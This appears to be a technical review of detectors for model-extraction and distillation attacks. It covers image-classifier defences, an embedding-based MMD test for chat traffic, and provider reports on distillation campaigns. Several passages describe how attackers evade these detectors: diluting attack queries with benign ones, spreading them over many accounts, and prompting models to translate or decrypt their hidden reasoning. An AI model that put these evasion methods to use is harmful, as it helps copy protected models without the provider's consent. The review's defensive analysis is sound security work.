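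Conditioning on the class fixes much but not all of the problem. Attackers still passed more often when honest clients used three classes than when they used all of them (14.5 against 8.0 percent on MNIST, and 1.8 against 1.1 percent on CIFAR-10). Conditioning also doesn't help a client whose images belong to no known class, because the model still assigns each image to a class, and the image probably lies far from that class's mean.

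The repair requires the provider to sort the training images by class to compute the summaries, and the model to assign each new query to one of those classes. This is possible for a classifier, which is trained on labelled data, but not for a chat model, because prompts don't come in a fixed set of classes. The provider could cluster benign prompts instead, but this would help only if the clusters matched the ways in which customers specialise. A customer whose narrow interest covered a small part of one large cluster would again look out-of-distribution.

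### When the attacker owns some real images

An attacker can try to hide photographs of other things among real images of the protected classes. Suppose that the attacker has $H$ real images and the detector accepts any window in which they make up at least $x$ percent. The attacker spaces them evenly and puts $M=\lceil 100/x\rceil-1$ other images after each one. Mei and colleagues show that the number of queries that pass is then

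$$H\times\min(N,\;M+1).$$

If $x$ is 10, a window of 64 lets ten queries through for each real image, and a window of 8 lets eight through. If $x$ is 1, they let through 64 and 8 queries per real image. Short windows therefore help most against this attack when a few real images are enough to disguise a window, but long windows measure the account's distribution more reliably.

Mei and colleagues tested such mixtures with windows of 64. Real images made up at most 10 percent of the queries, and at most 1 percent on the two easiest tasks. The table shows the accuracy of the copies in percent. The last column is for an attacker who trains only on the answers to the real images.

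| Task | Real images | Mixture, no defence | Mixture, with ADD | Real images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 600 | 98.6 | 24.8 | 88.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 76.2 | 18.6 | 54.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 87.1 | 10.6 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 89.3 | 25.9 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 61.7 | 9.4 | 36.6 |
| Flower-17 | 500 | 85.9 | 15.9 | 61.2 |

Mei and colleagues count the defence as robust because mixing leaves the attacker worse off than using the real images alone. That is true in every row, but an attacker who learns this can stop mixing. Queries that consist only of real images should pass the detector, so the fair comparison is between the third column and the last. By that comparison, the defence lowers the CIFAR-10 attacker's accuracy by 51 points with 500 real images and by 18.5 points with 5,000.

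These figures show how much the results depend on the assumption that attackers hold little data from the protected domain. Most mixtures were also not tested. Attack queries always made up at least 90 percent of the traffic, whereas the text detectors have to work at attacker fractions of 5 or 10 percent.

### FDINet's distances to typical training images

The older FDINet, by Yao and colleagues, also uses the protected model's features, but it takes them from several layers and trains a small detector on top. For each class, the provider picks as anchors the training images that the model classifies with the highest confidence, 100 per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 for the other tasks. For each query, the system measures the distance to every anchor of the predicted class at five layers of the network, which gives 500 distances for CIFAR-10.

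A small network uses these distances to decide whether a query looks like extraction. Yao and colleagues trained it on the model's training images and an auxiliary collection of outliers. The system raises an alarm if the share of flagged queries in a batch from one account exceeds a threshold. This batch-level check is essential because the network flagged up to about a third of benign queries on CIFAR-10 and 44 percent on traffic signs.

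In batches of 50 queries, FDINet caught at least 80 percent of the batches from each of the six attacks on each of the four tasks, with false alarm rates of at most 4.1 percent. In batches of 500, it caught 93 percent of the face photographs, while the near-duplicate detector had caught none. In the smaller batches, it did worst on photographs sent to the CIFAR-10 model, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the partial overlap between CIFAR-10 and the attackers' collection, CINIC-10.

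The defender's auxiliary outliers for CIFAR-10 also came from CINIC-10, although from a different part of it. The attackers and the defender shared a source for traffic signs and for skin lesions too, which may have helped FDINet. They used different collections only on the face task, where FDINet still caught 84 and 97 percent of batches of 50 photographs, so the shared source can't explain all of its success. A provider who guesses the attacker's source wrongly should still expect lower figures than those on the other three tasks.

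Yao and colleagues also tested an attacker who adjusts each photograph so that its features resemble those of real training images. The attacker cannot read the protected model's features, so they use a public pre-trained network instead. On CIFAR-10, the adjustment reduced the detection rate for one attack that used photographs from 80 to 51 percent with one public network and to 32 percent with another. The detector therefore missed about half to two-thirds of the batches, although Yao and colleagues call the decrease slight. Attacks with altered copies or generated images gained almost nothing from the adjustment. The weakness probably affects ADD as well, because a public network and a commercial classifier of everyday objects learn similar features.

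Attackers could also evade FDINet by adding benign queries until each batch of 50 passed. This took 2.5 to 5.8 times as many queries in total, depending on the task and the attack, so FDINet stopped working once attack queries fell to between 40 and 17 percent of the total.

FDINet also includes a method for finding accounts that work together. It discards accounts that look benign, then tests whether the average distances of the two accounts in each remaining pair differ significantly. If they don't, it treats the accounts as partners. On a simulated platform with 100 clients, 2 to 20 of which belonged to the attacker, it identified partners with over 91 percent accuracy.

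This test is risky because a failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Each simulated client sent 50,000 queries, but accounts with a few hundred queries each, like those in the campaigns against Anthropic, would give the test so little data that it might link almost any two of them. The printed accuracy formula also covers only pairs of the attacker's own accounts, so it does not count honest accounts that the system links by mistake.

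Even with plenty of data, similar queries do not prove that one party controls the accounts sending them. FDINet confused two different attacks because both used the same photographs. Honest groups also send similar queries. In Khilar's experiments on chat traffic, groups of 3 or 10 accounts that ran a standard set of school mathematics problems through the model triggered a test for coordinated accounts in 79 to 80 percent of weeks. Distillation campaigns triggered it about as often.

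### B4B's measure of how widely a client ranges

Some providers sell access to an encoder. Customers send images or text, receive embeddings, and train small classifiers on them. Such an encoder has no classes, and its training data are so diverse that few queries fall outside their range. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak et al., 2023) instead measures how much of the embedding space a client's queries cover. An honest customer usually has one task, whose embeddings cluster in a small region, while an attacker trying to copy the whole encoder needs examples from across the space.

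To measure coverage, the system assigns each embedding to one of 4,096 buckets by locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put nearby vectors in the same bucket. For example, a vector can lie on either side of each of twelve random planes through the space, which gives $2^{12}=4{,}096$ combinations, one per bucket. The system records which buckets a client has filled, so it doesn't need to compare pairs of queries.

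Dubiński and colleagues tested this on an encoder trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. After 50,000 queries, clients with ordinary tasks, such as recognising clothes or house numbers, filled less than 30 percent of the buckets. An attacker who sent ImageNet photographs filled about 80 percent after 100,000 queries. Photographs from LAION-5B, a collection from the web, also filled a large fraction, so the signal did not depend on the attacker using the encoder's training data.

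The number of buckets needs tuning. The ImageNet queries filled every bucket after about 50,000 queries when there were 256, but never filled more than 40 percent when there were 16,384.

Coverage varies continuously between customers and attackers, which makes it hard to choose a limit. For example, photographs of 118 dog breeds from ImageNet covered more than CIFAR-10 but less than all of ImageNet. Dubiński and colleagues therefore add noise to the embeddings, increasing it steeply with coverage, instead of cutting clients off at a threshold. When the noise reached full strength at 80 percent coverage, an honest client's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.2 percent, compared with 90.4 percent without the defence. When it reached full strength at 30 percent coverage, accuracy fell to 88.1 percent. The four honest tasks were all fairly simple, and the researchers expect that stricter settings could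 harm clients with more complicated ones.

### Different definitions of suspicious traffic

The three designs can disagree about the same client. Each makes a characteristic error on honest clients and can miss a certain kind of attacker.

| Detector | What raises the score | Honest client most at risk | Attacker most likely to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADD | Queries lie far from the training images of their predicted class | One with objects outside the known classes | One with many real images of the right kind |
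| FDINet | Many queries resemble the defender's outliers more than its training images | One whose images resemble those outliers | One whose photographs overlap with the training domain |
| B4B | Queries spread over much of the embedding space | One with very varied material | One who wants a single narrow skill |

If a clinic sends only X-rays to a general image service, its queries would probably lie far from every class mean, so ADD would flag it, but they would fill few of B4B's buckets. A picture archive that sends photographs of everything would pass ADD as long as the pictures belong to known classes, but B4B would treat it as an attacker because its queries fill many buckets. ADD's window holds only the latest queries, whereas B4B's buckets stay full, so under B4B a long-term customer whose projects change will slowly come to look more like an attacker.

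A provider could lower the false alarm rate by acting only when both signals are high, but it would then miss attackers who copy one skill at a time, as in the distillation campaigns Anthropic described, each aimed at a narrow capability. B4B also has trouble with an attacker who gives each account its own subject, which keeps every account's coverage low. Dubiński and colleagues respond by altering each client's embeddings differently, so that the attacker can't easily combine them. This is possible for a service that returns vectors, but not for one that returns class labels or text.

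*QUEEN* (2024) uses the same features to estimate how sensitive each query is, adds up the values over a client's queries, and judges for each class whether the queries so far could support training a copy. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) checks whether a client's successive queries keep moving in the same direction through feature space, as they should when an attacker refines queries step by step. Thesia and Suthar expect the cosine between successive steps to average about 0 for honest clients, but if honest queries are independent, the average should be near −0.5, because a step from a typical point tends to lead back towards the middle. A provider who adopts this score should therefore measure its benign level on real clients instead of assuming zero.

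## Monitoring language-model traffic with a general text encoder

ADD is hard to adapt to a chat service because chat prompts don't come in fixed classes. In their June 2026 detector, Liu and colleagues use a sentence encoder instead of the protected model's own features. Sentence encoders are small language models, available for anyone to download, that are trained to give similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. The defender trains nothing, needs no access to the protected model's internals, and has to supply only a log of past benign queries.

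### From a benign log to an alarm

The encoder is bge-small-en-v1.5, a compact model for English text, and every embedding is scaled to length 1. Calibration follows the general procedure for setting an MMD threshold from benign traffic, with 80 percent of the log as the reference pool and 20 percent held back to measure false alarms. The threshold $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of 1,000 scores, each of which compares two benign batches of 1,500 queries. In use, the detector compares a live window $T$ of 1,500 queries with 20 reference batches $R_1,\dots,R_{20}$ of the same size and raises an alarm if the average score exceeds the threshold:

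$$s(T)=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{\ell=1}^{20}\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2_u(R_\ell,T)>\tau.$$

The method takes little compute. Embedding and scoring 300 windows took 396 seconds, or less than a millisecond per query. Switching to 5 reference batches and 250 calibration scores lowered the time to 351 seconds. When Liu and colleagues tried each change separately, neither affected the results much.

A provider would still have to decide which text to embed. This encoder accepts at most 512 tokens (word fragments), about a page of text, while a request from a coding agent may contain a long system prompt, several files and all earlier messages. Embedding the first page would mostly capture the system prompt, while embedding only the latest message would miss a fixed instruction at the start, such as the one Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign added to its requests. The test queries are mostly short, so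 the experiments don't help with this choice.

### Fourteen pairings of attack and honest queries

Liu and colleagues took attack queries from four published extraction methods and paired them with honest queries from public datasets.

- Query-Efficient-Med generates its own medical questions. The honest queries are conversations about medicine from WildChat, a public log of people's chats with ChatGPT.
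- Model Leeching wraps questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, in an instruction template. The honest queries are the same kind of SQuAD questions without the template.
- MeaeQ selects passages of Wikipedia text that suit the target's task. There are four sources of honest queries: social-media posts from a hate-speech collection, news articles (AG News), sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and whole film reviews (IMDB).
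- The BERT-API attack comes in two versions, one that sends strings of random words and one that sends real Wikipedia text. Each version meets four kinds of honest query: SST-2 sentences, sentence pairs from a test of logical inference (MNLI), SQuAD questions, and yes-or-no questions (BoolQ).

Of the fourteen pairings, only the medical one uses honest queries from a chat log. The other thirteen resemble a service that performs one fixed task, such as judging whether a review is favourable.

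For each pairing, Liu and colleagues built 50 benign windows, 50 windows of attack queries only, and 50 windows at each of four attacker fractions. They repeated everything with three random splits of the data.

They also adapted six older methods to the same embeddings, windows and benign calibration. PRADA uses the distances between neighbouring queries, and SEAT counts similar pairs. CAP, originally a defence that distorts a model's outputs, here only measures how much of the embedding space a window covers. DATE trains a small language model to detect words that a program has swapped into benign queries, and scores a new query as anomalous if the model classifies many of the query's real words as replacements. Of the other two methods, one averages the Mahalanobis distance over the window and the other averages the energy score.

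The table shows the percentage of windows each detector flagged, averaged over the fourteen pairings.

| Detector | Benign windows | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Energy | 14.3 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| DATE | 12.5 | 39.7 | 56.7 | 86.1 | 95.0 | 99.3 |
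| SEAT | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 97.9 | 100 |
| CAP | 16.8 | 26.4 | 34.8 | 61.9 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 77.8 |

On a service with 10 million queries a day, or about 6,700 windows of 1,500 queries, MMD would raise about 20 false alarms a day and the Mahalanobis detector about 950. A team could not investigate 950 windows a day, so the Mahalanobis detector's higher detection rate at the 5 percent fraction is of little use on average.

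The Mahalanobis detector did better than MMD in three pairings, though the averages don't show this. One is the comparison with hate-speech posts described earlier. The other two are MeaeQ queries against news and against SST-2 sentences, where the Mahalanobis detector flagged less than 1 percent of benign windows and caught 99 and 100 percent of windows at the 5 percent fraction, while MMD caught 28 and 95 percent. A provider can't know in advance whether its traffic resembles these pairings, but it can use the held-back benign queries to check whether the Mahalanobis detector's false alarm rate is tolerable.

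SEAT, PRADA, CAP and DATE had to be adapted for text because they were designed for attacks that push the score in one direction, and text attacks can push it in either. Liu and colleagues changed them to raise an alarm when the score was abnormal in either direction. This increased SEAT's average detection rate from 34 to 78 percent and its false alarm rate from 7 to 13 percent. PRADA remained erratic, and with MeaeQ queries against news, it flagged 41 percent of benign windows and only 10 percent of windows that consisted entirely of attack queries.

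### Why a 5 percent threshold produced 0.3 percent false alarms

A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag 5 percent of benign windows, but this one flagged 0.3 percent because of the mismatch between averaged live scores and unaveraged calibration scores. Liu and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but it fits their results with different numbers of reference batches:

| Reference batches per window | False alarm rate | Detection rate at 5% attack queries |
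|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 56.4% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 59.4% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 59.6% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 60.9% |

If the batches are independent, averaging over 20 of them puts the threshold about three standard deviations above the benign mean, instead of 1.6. Averaging also slightly raised the detection rate, because it reduces the noise in attack windows too.

Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile should give a 10 percent false alarm rate, but the rate was 1.6 percent on the five pairings that Liu and colleagues used for sensitivity tests. Detection of attacks that make up 5 percent of traffic rose from 74.4 to 83.6 percent. A provider willing to accept a true 5 percent false alarm rate could lower the threshold further, to about half the published value. Because squared MMD grows with the square of the attack's share of traffic, the detector would then catch attacks at 3.7 percent of traffic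 about as often as it now catches those at 5 percent.

The 0.3 percent false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from about six alarms in 2,100 benign windows, and many of those windows share queries. BoolQ, for example, has about 16,000 questions, so the held-back fifth contains at most 3,200, and two random windows of 1,500 from that set share 700 or more questions on average. Windows that overlap this much tend to be flagged together or not at all, so the estimate is less precise than one from 2,100 separate windows would be.

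### What the average detection rate hides

At an attacker fraction of 5 percent, a window contains 75 attack queries and 1,425 benign ones. MMD's detection rate at this fraction averaged 59.0 percent, but it caught every window in some pairings and almost none in others.

| Attack queries | Honest queries | Detected at 5% | Detected at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Leeching template | SQuAD questions | 100 | 100 |
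| MeaeQ | IMDB reviews | 100 | 100 |
| MeaeQ | SST-2 sentences | 94.7 | 100 |
| Random words | BoolQ questions | 90.7 | 100 |
| Random words | SST-2 sentences | 88.0 | 100 |
| Random words | SQuAD questions | 86.0 | 100 |
| Random words | MNLI sentence pairs | 65.3 | 100 |
| MeaeQ | Hate-speech posts | 54.0 | 100 |
| Wikipedia text | SST-2 sentences | 52.7 | 100 |
| Medical questions | Medical chats | 46.7 | 100 |
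| MeaeQ | News articles | 28.0 | 99.3 |
| Wikipedia text | MNLI sentence pairs | 11.3 | 100 |
| Wikipedia text | SQuAD questions | 4.0 | 60.7 |
| Wikipedia text | BoolQ questions | 4.0 | 51.3 |

The BERT-API attack was tested with both random words and real Wikipedia text on four tasks, and the random words were easier to detect on all four. Random words don't resemble anything a customer would write. In the two hardest pairings, the attack used Wikipedia text and the honest queries were questions people wrote about Wikipedia passages, so both covered the same subjects.

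The detector probably gets its perfect score on Model Leeching by detecting the template around the attack queries. The attack and honest queries in this pairing both come from SQuAD, and the template is the main difference between them. An attacker could evade the detector by rewording the template for each question or leaving it out. An honest company that wraps its customers' questions in its own template would also produce the same kind of shift.

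Some of the averages are also unstable. The average detection rate for the medical questions is 46.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 37 points over the three random splits. A provider with one log and one split could get a detector that catches most of these attacks or very few.

Larger windows would help the detector catch the hard pairings. At the 10 percent fraction, it catches slightly more than half of the windows with Wikipedia text against SQuAD or BoolQ questions, so the squared MMD must be close to the threshold. At 5 percent, the squared MMD is a quarter as large. Since the threshold is inversely proportional to the window size, the detector would need windows of about 6,000 queries to catch half of the attacks at that fraction.

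### Smaller windows and single accounts

Liu and colleagues varied the window size on the five pairings from their sensitivity tests. At the 5 percent fraction, the detector caught 1.2 percent of windows with 100 queries and 74.4 percent of windows with 1,500. At 10 percent, it caught 4.8 percent of the 100-query windows and 93.6 percent of the 1,500-query windows. The false alarm rate never exceeded 1.2 percent.

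By the dilution law, detection depends on the window size multiplied by the square of the attacker fraction. The measured detection rate rises with this product, from 4.8 percent at a product of 1 (a window of 100 with a 10 percent attacker fraction) to 74.4 percent at 3.75 (a window of 1,500 at 5 percent) and 93.6 percent at 15 (a window of 1,500 at 10 percent).

For a window of 100 queries that all serve the attack, the product is 100, and the detector caught nearly all such windows. So the default of 1,500 queries is needed only when attack queries are mixed with other traffic. A provider could run two tests, with short windows for individual accounts and long ones for traffic pooled from many accounts. Short windows would cover the small fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's February report if those accounts sent little besides attack queries. The short windows would need their own threshold,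 set using traffic from real individual customers.

### Attackers who choose queries to look benign

Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who try to avoid detection while sending MeaeQ queries to an SST-2 classifier. One attacker penalised sets of queries with a high MMD when choosing what to send. Another picked the queries closest to the region the detector accepts.

| Attacker | Detected at 5% | Detected at 10% or more | Copy's accuracy | Copy's agreement with the target |
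|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0 | 100 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| Penalises high MMD | 70.0 | 100 | 67.4 | 70.1 |
| Stays close to benign queries | 78.0 | 100 | 67.1 | 70.9 |

Evasion was not worthwhile for the attacker in this test. The detector still caught at least 70 percent of windows at the 5 percent fraction, and the copies lost about nine percentage points of accuracy. SST-2 has two labels, so guessing gives about 50 percent accuracy, and the loss was a third of the original attacker's gain over guessing.

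However, these attackers could choose only from Wikipedia text, very little of which reads like a film review. Film reviews are easy to find on the web. An attacker who used them would send queries that resemble the honest ones and suit the task better, and would probably not have to give up accuracy to avoid detection. In the later benchmark of extraction defences, the attack that drew on public chat logs avoided this trade-off in a similar way. Liu and colleagues call their test representative rather than exhaustive and don't claim a complete defence against adaptive attackers.

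### What providers say about their own detection

A window of embeddings could in principle reveal the repetition and narrow focus that Anthropic's February report describes. The report also says that the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic, shared payment methods and coordinated their timing, apparently to spread the load, but embeddings contain none of these signs. Anthropic says it has built classifiers, "behavioral fingerprinting" systems and tools for finding coordinated accounts, but does not describe how they work.

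In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The methods focus on the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许), a Chinese news report on the announcement, describes a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract this reasoning, such as requests to translate it or to write it inside particular tags. The classifier has a false alarm rate below 0.1 percent. Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

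These safeguards also affect honest customers. If they block 0.1 percent of ordinary requests, a client sending 10,000 a day would have about ten blocked, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. According to Anthropic's documentation, the API for its newer models also checks whether a client has edited the conversation around a block of reasoning, without trying to tell attackers from customers. Such editing is a common distillation technique but also has legitimate uses, so some developers have had to change their software.

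OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning in a visible form. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that they copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI found 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. It attributed a core cluster of the activity to people working for Moonshot but did not publish technical evidence. By November, OpenAI had added classifiers that scan the model's outputs for leaked reasoning. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that extraction attempts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra in an internal test and 0.2 percent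 against GPT-6.2 Astra.

Google (2026) says it has mitigated frequent extraction attacks by private companies around the world and disabled the accounts involved. TechInformed reports that in one cluster of more than 100,000 prompts, users tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning.

None of the three companies appears to have publicly described a test that compares a window of traffic with a benign reference set. This is weak evidence that they don't use one, since they have reasons to keep such details from attackers. OpenAI told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

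A window test would have suited the July campaign poorly because users sent only four matching prompts each on average, whereas a filter for requests to decrypt hidden reasoning needs only one prompt. No account would have filled even a short window, and pooling accounts would have diluted the attack prompts with ordinary traffic. If the service received 100 million prompts over those two days, an invented figure that is probably too low, attack prompts would have made up 0.016 percent of the traffic. At that fraction, even the moderate detection rate that Liu and colleagues measured at 5 percent would have required a window of almost 150 million prompts.

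Such filters don't stop an attacker who collects ordinary answers. According to 许, Anthropic found that a student model trained on Claude's full reasoning solved 80.4 percent of the tasks in a programming benchmark, and one trained on summaries of the reasoning still solved 71.8 percent. Prompts that collect summaries and answers need not contain anything unusual. In its *Issue Brief* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists common distillation methods, such as asking a model to grade other models' answers or to generate training data, and notes that each also has benign uses. Detecting extraction of this kind requires evidence from many queries together or from information about the accounts.

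Account information is useful, but attackers can falsify part of it. Just Security cites OpenAI's disclosure to Congress that DeepSeek employees got around its access restrictions through third-party routers that hid where requests came from. The NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies (2026) recommends watching for signs that are harder to hide because they follow from the volume of data an extractor needs: new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, usage that is high for the subscription type, and throughput on the scale of a large company. It also warns that campaigns spread requests over several providers, so no single provider sees the whole attack.

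A detector that uses only the text of queries can also miss a change that other records show. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If the prompts stayed the same, so did their embeddings. A log of which model each account calls would have recorded the switch, although many honest customers also move to a new model on its release day.

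## How far the result depends on the defender's data

Liu and colleagues' text detector needs no training and no examples of attacks, only a log of past queries. Most of the image detectors need more data, for up to three purposes: training the encoder, representing benign traffic, and showing a network what attack queries might look like. An encoder trained on too narrow a collection may place unrelated queries close together. A benign reference set that leaves out some customers makes those customers look like outliers, and a detector trained on the wrong kind of outlier may miss real attacks.

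Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, retrain the protected classifier on real outliers so that it gives them low-confidence answers. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, place a second classifier in front of the protected one and train it to separate the service's own images from web photographs. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SAME*, use no outliers. Their detector reconstructs each query from a partly hidden copy and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an attack. All three image detectors judge each query separately, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts.

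| Detector | Data that trains the encoder | Benign reference | Attack or outlier examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour rule, SEAT | Images and altered copies of them | Only to set the cutoffs | None |
| VarDetect | Training images, without labels | The codes of those images | Training images blended with noise |
| ADD | None beyond the protected model's own training | Training images, sorted by class | None |
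| FDINet | None beyond the protected model's own training | 20 to 100 typical training images per class | A real auxiliary collection |
| B4B | None | Only to decide how fast the noise grows | None |
| Adaptive misinformation, by Kariyappa and Qureshi | Labelled training images | Only to set the threshold | A real auxiliary collection |
| Filter by Atli and colleagues | A public network; only the last layer is new | Training images | 90,000 web photographs |
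| SAME | Labelled training images | Only to set the threshold | None |
| MMD on text, by Liu and colleagues | None; the encoder is public | A log of benign queries | None |

Most of the detectors in the table need the protected model's training data. A company that trained an image classifier has those images, and they resemble what its customers send. A chat provider has to start from a log of customer queries instead.

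### Real outliers, artificial outliers and none

A classifier returns a probability for each class, and the highest of these tends to be larger for images like the training data than for others. Kariyappa and Qureshi widen this gap with outlier exposure, a technique from Hendrycks and colleagues that also trains the classifier to assign equal probabilities to all classes for outliers. The outliers were handwritten Japanese characters for the digit and clothing classifiers, ImageNet photographs for the CIFAR-10 classifier, and indoor scenes for a flower classifier. In each test, the attacker used a different image collection from the defender's outliers.

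When the highest probability $y_{\max}$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, the system answers from a second network $\hat f$, which has learned to give wrong answers. The client receives the mixture

$$y'=(1-\alpha)\,f(x)+\alpha\,\hat f(x),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(y_{\max}-\tau)}}.$$

With $\nu=1000$, the switch between true and false answers is almost a step. The response is weighted 99.995 percent toward the true answer for a query 0.01 above the threshold, and 99.995 percent toward the false one for a query 0.01 below it. An honest client just below the threshold therefore gets a wrong answer with no sign of the switch.

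The defence lowered the accuracy of stolen copies by up to 40 percent and that of the protected models by less than half a percent. In a harsher setting on the flower task, the copy reached 14.3 percent accuracy, against 63.6 percent under an older defence that distorts every answer. But that setting also lowered the protected model's accuracy for honest clients from 98.2 to about 91 percent.

Atli and colleagues took features from a public network already trained to classify ImageNet and trained only a new last layer, which takes minutes on an ordinary processor. In their tests, honest clients sent the protected model's test images. Attackers sent either ImageNet photographs the filter had not seen in training or photographs from OpenImages, another large collection. The table gives percentages, and its last column is the accuracy of a copy trained on 100,000 ImageNet photographs without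 any defence.

| Protected task | Classes also in ImageNet | ImageNet queries caught | OpenImages queries caught | Honest queries refused | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech) | 42 | 63 | 61 | 41–44 | 72.2 |
| Bird species | 1 | 93 | 93 | 7 | 70.9 |
| Retina scans | 0 | 99 | 99 | 1 | 53.5 |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 99 | 99 | 1 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 96 | 96 | 4 | 88.2 |

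The filter did as well on OpenImages as on ImageNet, so a defender does not have to guess which collection of web photographs the attacker will use. It failed on Caltech, whose subjects are similar to those in the attacker's photographs.

The CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign figures may overstate how well the method works. Those images are only 32 pixels wide, and Atli and colleagues enlarged them to 224 pixels to fit the network. Enlarging them makes them blurrier than ordinary photographs, so the last layer could have learned to separate blurred pictures from sharp ones. Xie and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They tested outlier exposure on a CIFAR-10 model with an attacker who sent CIFAR-100 images, which are just as small. The AUROC was only 77.4, even though the outliers in training were real photographs.

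Their own detector, SAME, has two parts. The first is a masked autoencoder, which hides part of an image and learns to fill in the rest. After training on the protected model's images, it reconstructs similar images well and others badly. This alone does not catch altered copies of real images, which it reconstructs as well as honest queries. Xie and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary classifier, which has the same architecture as the protected one but learns from reconstructed images. On an honest query the two classifiers tend to agree. On an altered copy they tend to differ, presumably because the reconstruction removes the alteration that had swayed the protected model. With $\hat x$ for the reconstructed image, $F_V$ for the protected classifier and $F_{aux}$ for the auxiliary one, the score is

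$$S(x)=\alpha\,\|x-\hat x\|^2+(1-\alpha)\,\|F_V(x)-F_{aux}(\hat x)\|^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

The next table compares SAME with outlier exposure by AUROC. The last column gives the percentage of honest queries that SAME flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of attack queries.

| Protected model | Attack queries | Outlier exposure | SAME | Honest queries flagged by SAME |
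|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Altered copies | 58.7 | 93.3 | 27.4 |
| MNIST | Digits from EMNIST | 91.8 | 99.4 | 1.3 |
| MNIST | Generated images | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered copies | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 77.4 | 84.0 | 44.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Generated images | 74.0 | 97.6 | 12.5 |

(The paper's running text gives 92.5 and 100 for SAME in the last two rows. The figures here come from its table, and they agree with a second run that used more queries.)

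SAME matched or beat outlier exposure in every comparison, without using any outliers. Outlier exposure also lowered the protected model's accuracy to 80.8 percent, compared with 83.3 percent with SAME, and took nine times as long to train. Real outliers therefore seem to add little for a defender who can train a good model of normal images. They worked better than noise outliers like VarDetect's in the single-image tests described earlier, but neither kind prepares a detector for altered copies of the service's own images.

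On CIFAR-10, SAME's scores are too weak to justify acting on a single query, because a threshold that catches most attack queries also flags about half of the honest ones. The problem is worse when attacks are rare. When attack queries fell from half of the traffic to 1 percent, the AUROC fell only from 89.4 to 86.9, but the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision of an alarm, fell from 94 to 51. Xie and colleagues interpret the increase in this area as attacks become more common as an improved ability to identify them, but a higher share of attack queries raises the precision of any detector.

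Averaging SAME's scores over each account's queries would help, and the design allows it. If the scores followed normal distributions, an AUROC of 84 would put the average attack query 1.4 standard deviations above the average honest one. Averaging over 20 queries would widen the gap to six standard deviations of the average. The real scores have long tails, so the same separation would take more than 20 queries. Averaging by account would also remove SAME's protection against attackers with many accounts.

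### When the attacker has the right kind of data

Kariyappa and Qureshi assume a "data-limited" attacker, who has at most a few images of the kind the model handles. In 2019 they wrote that all existing attacks sent out-of-distribution queries, and they tested only attacks that did. Atli and colleagues dispute the assumption because someone who knows what an API does can collect suitable images from public datasets, search engines and data vendors. These queries look like a customer's, so they argue that their filter would then be no more accurate than random guessing. They consider this limitation inherent in every method that looks for out-of-distribution queries.

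They argued this case but did not test it. Their closest experiment used Caltech, where the filter flagged 63 percent of attack queries and 44 percent of honest ones. The filter is useless for judging single queries at those rates, but its flags are still informative when pooled over an account. If queries were independent, flagging any account with at least 55 suspicious queries among its last 100 would catch about 96 percent of accounts that send only ImageNet photographs and wrongly flag about 2 percent of honest accounts. The independence assumption favors the detector, because a customer who sends only pictures of the objects that Caltech shares with ImageNet would probably exceed the limit, and an attacker who sends only Caltech-like pictures would stay under it.

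Studies disagree on how much an attacker loses by sending unsuitable data. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) finds that in-distribution data account for most of the success of current extraction attacks, and that adding out-of-distribution queries to save money makes little difference. But Mei and colleagues more than doubled the accuracy of their attacker's copy by adding photographs of other things to 500 real CIFAR-10 images. Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as out-of-distribution. A general collection of photographs contains many animals and vehicles, the subjects of CIFAR-10. When Atli and colleagues attacked their other models with only retina scans, the copies reached just 3.9 to 41.9 percent accuracy.

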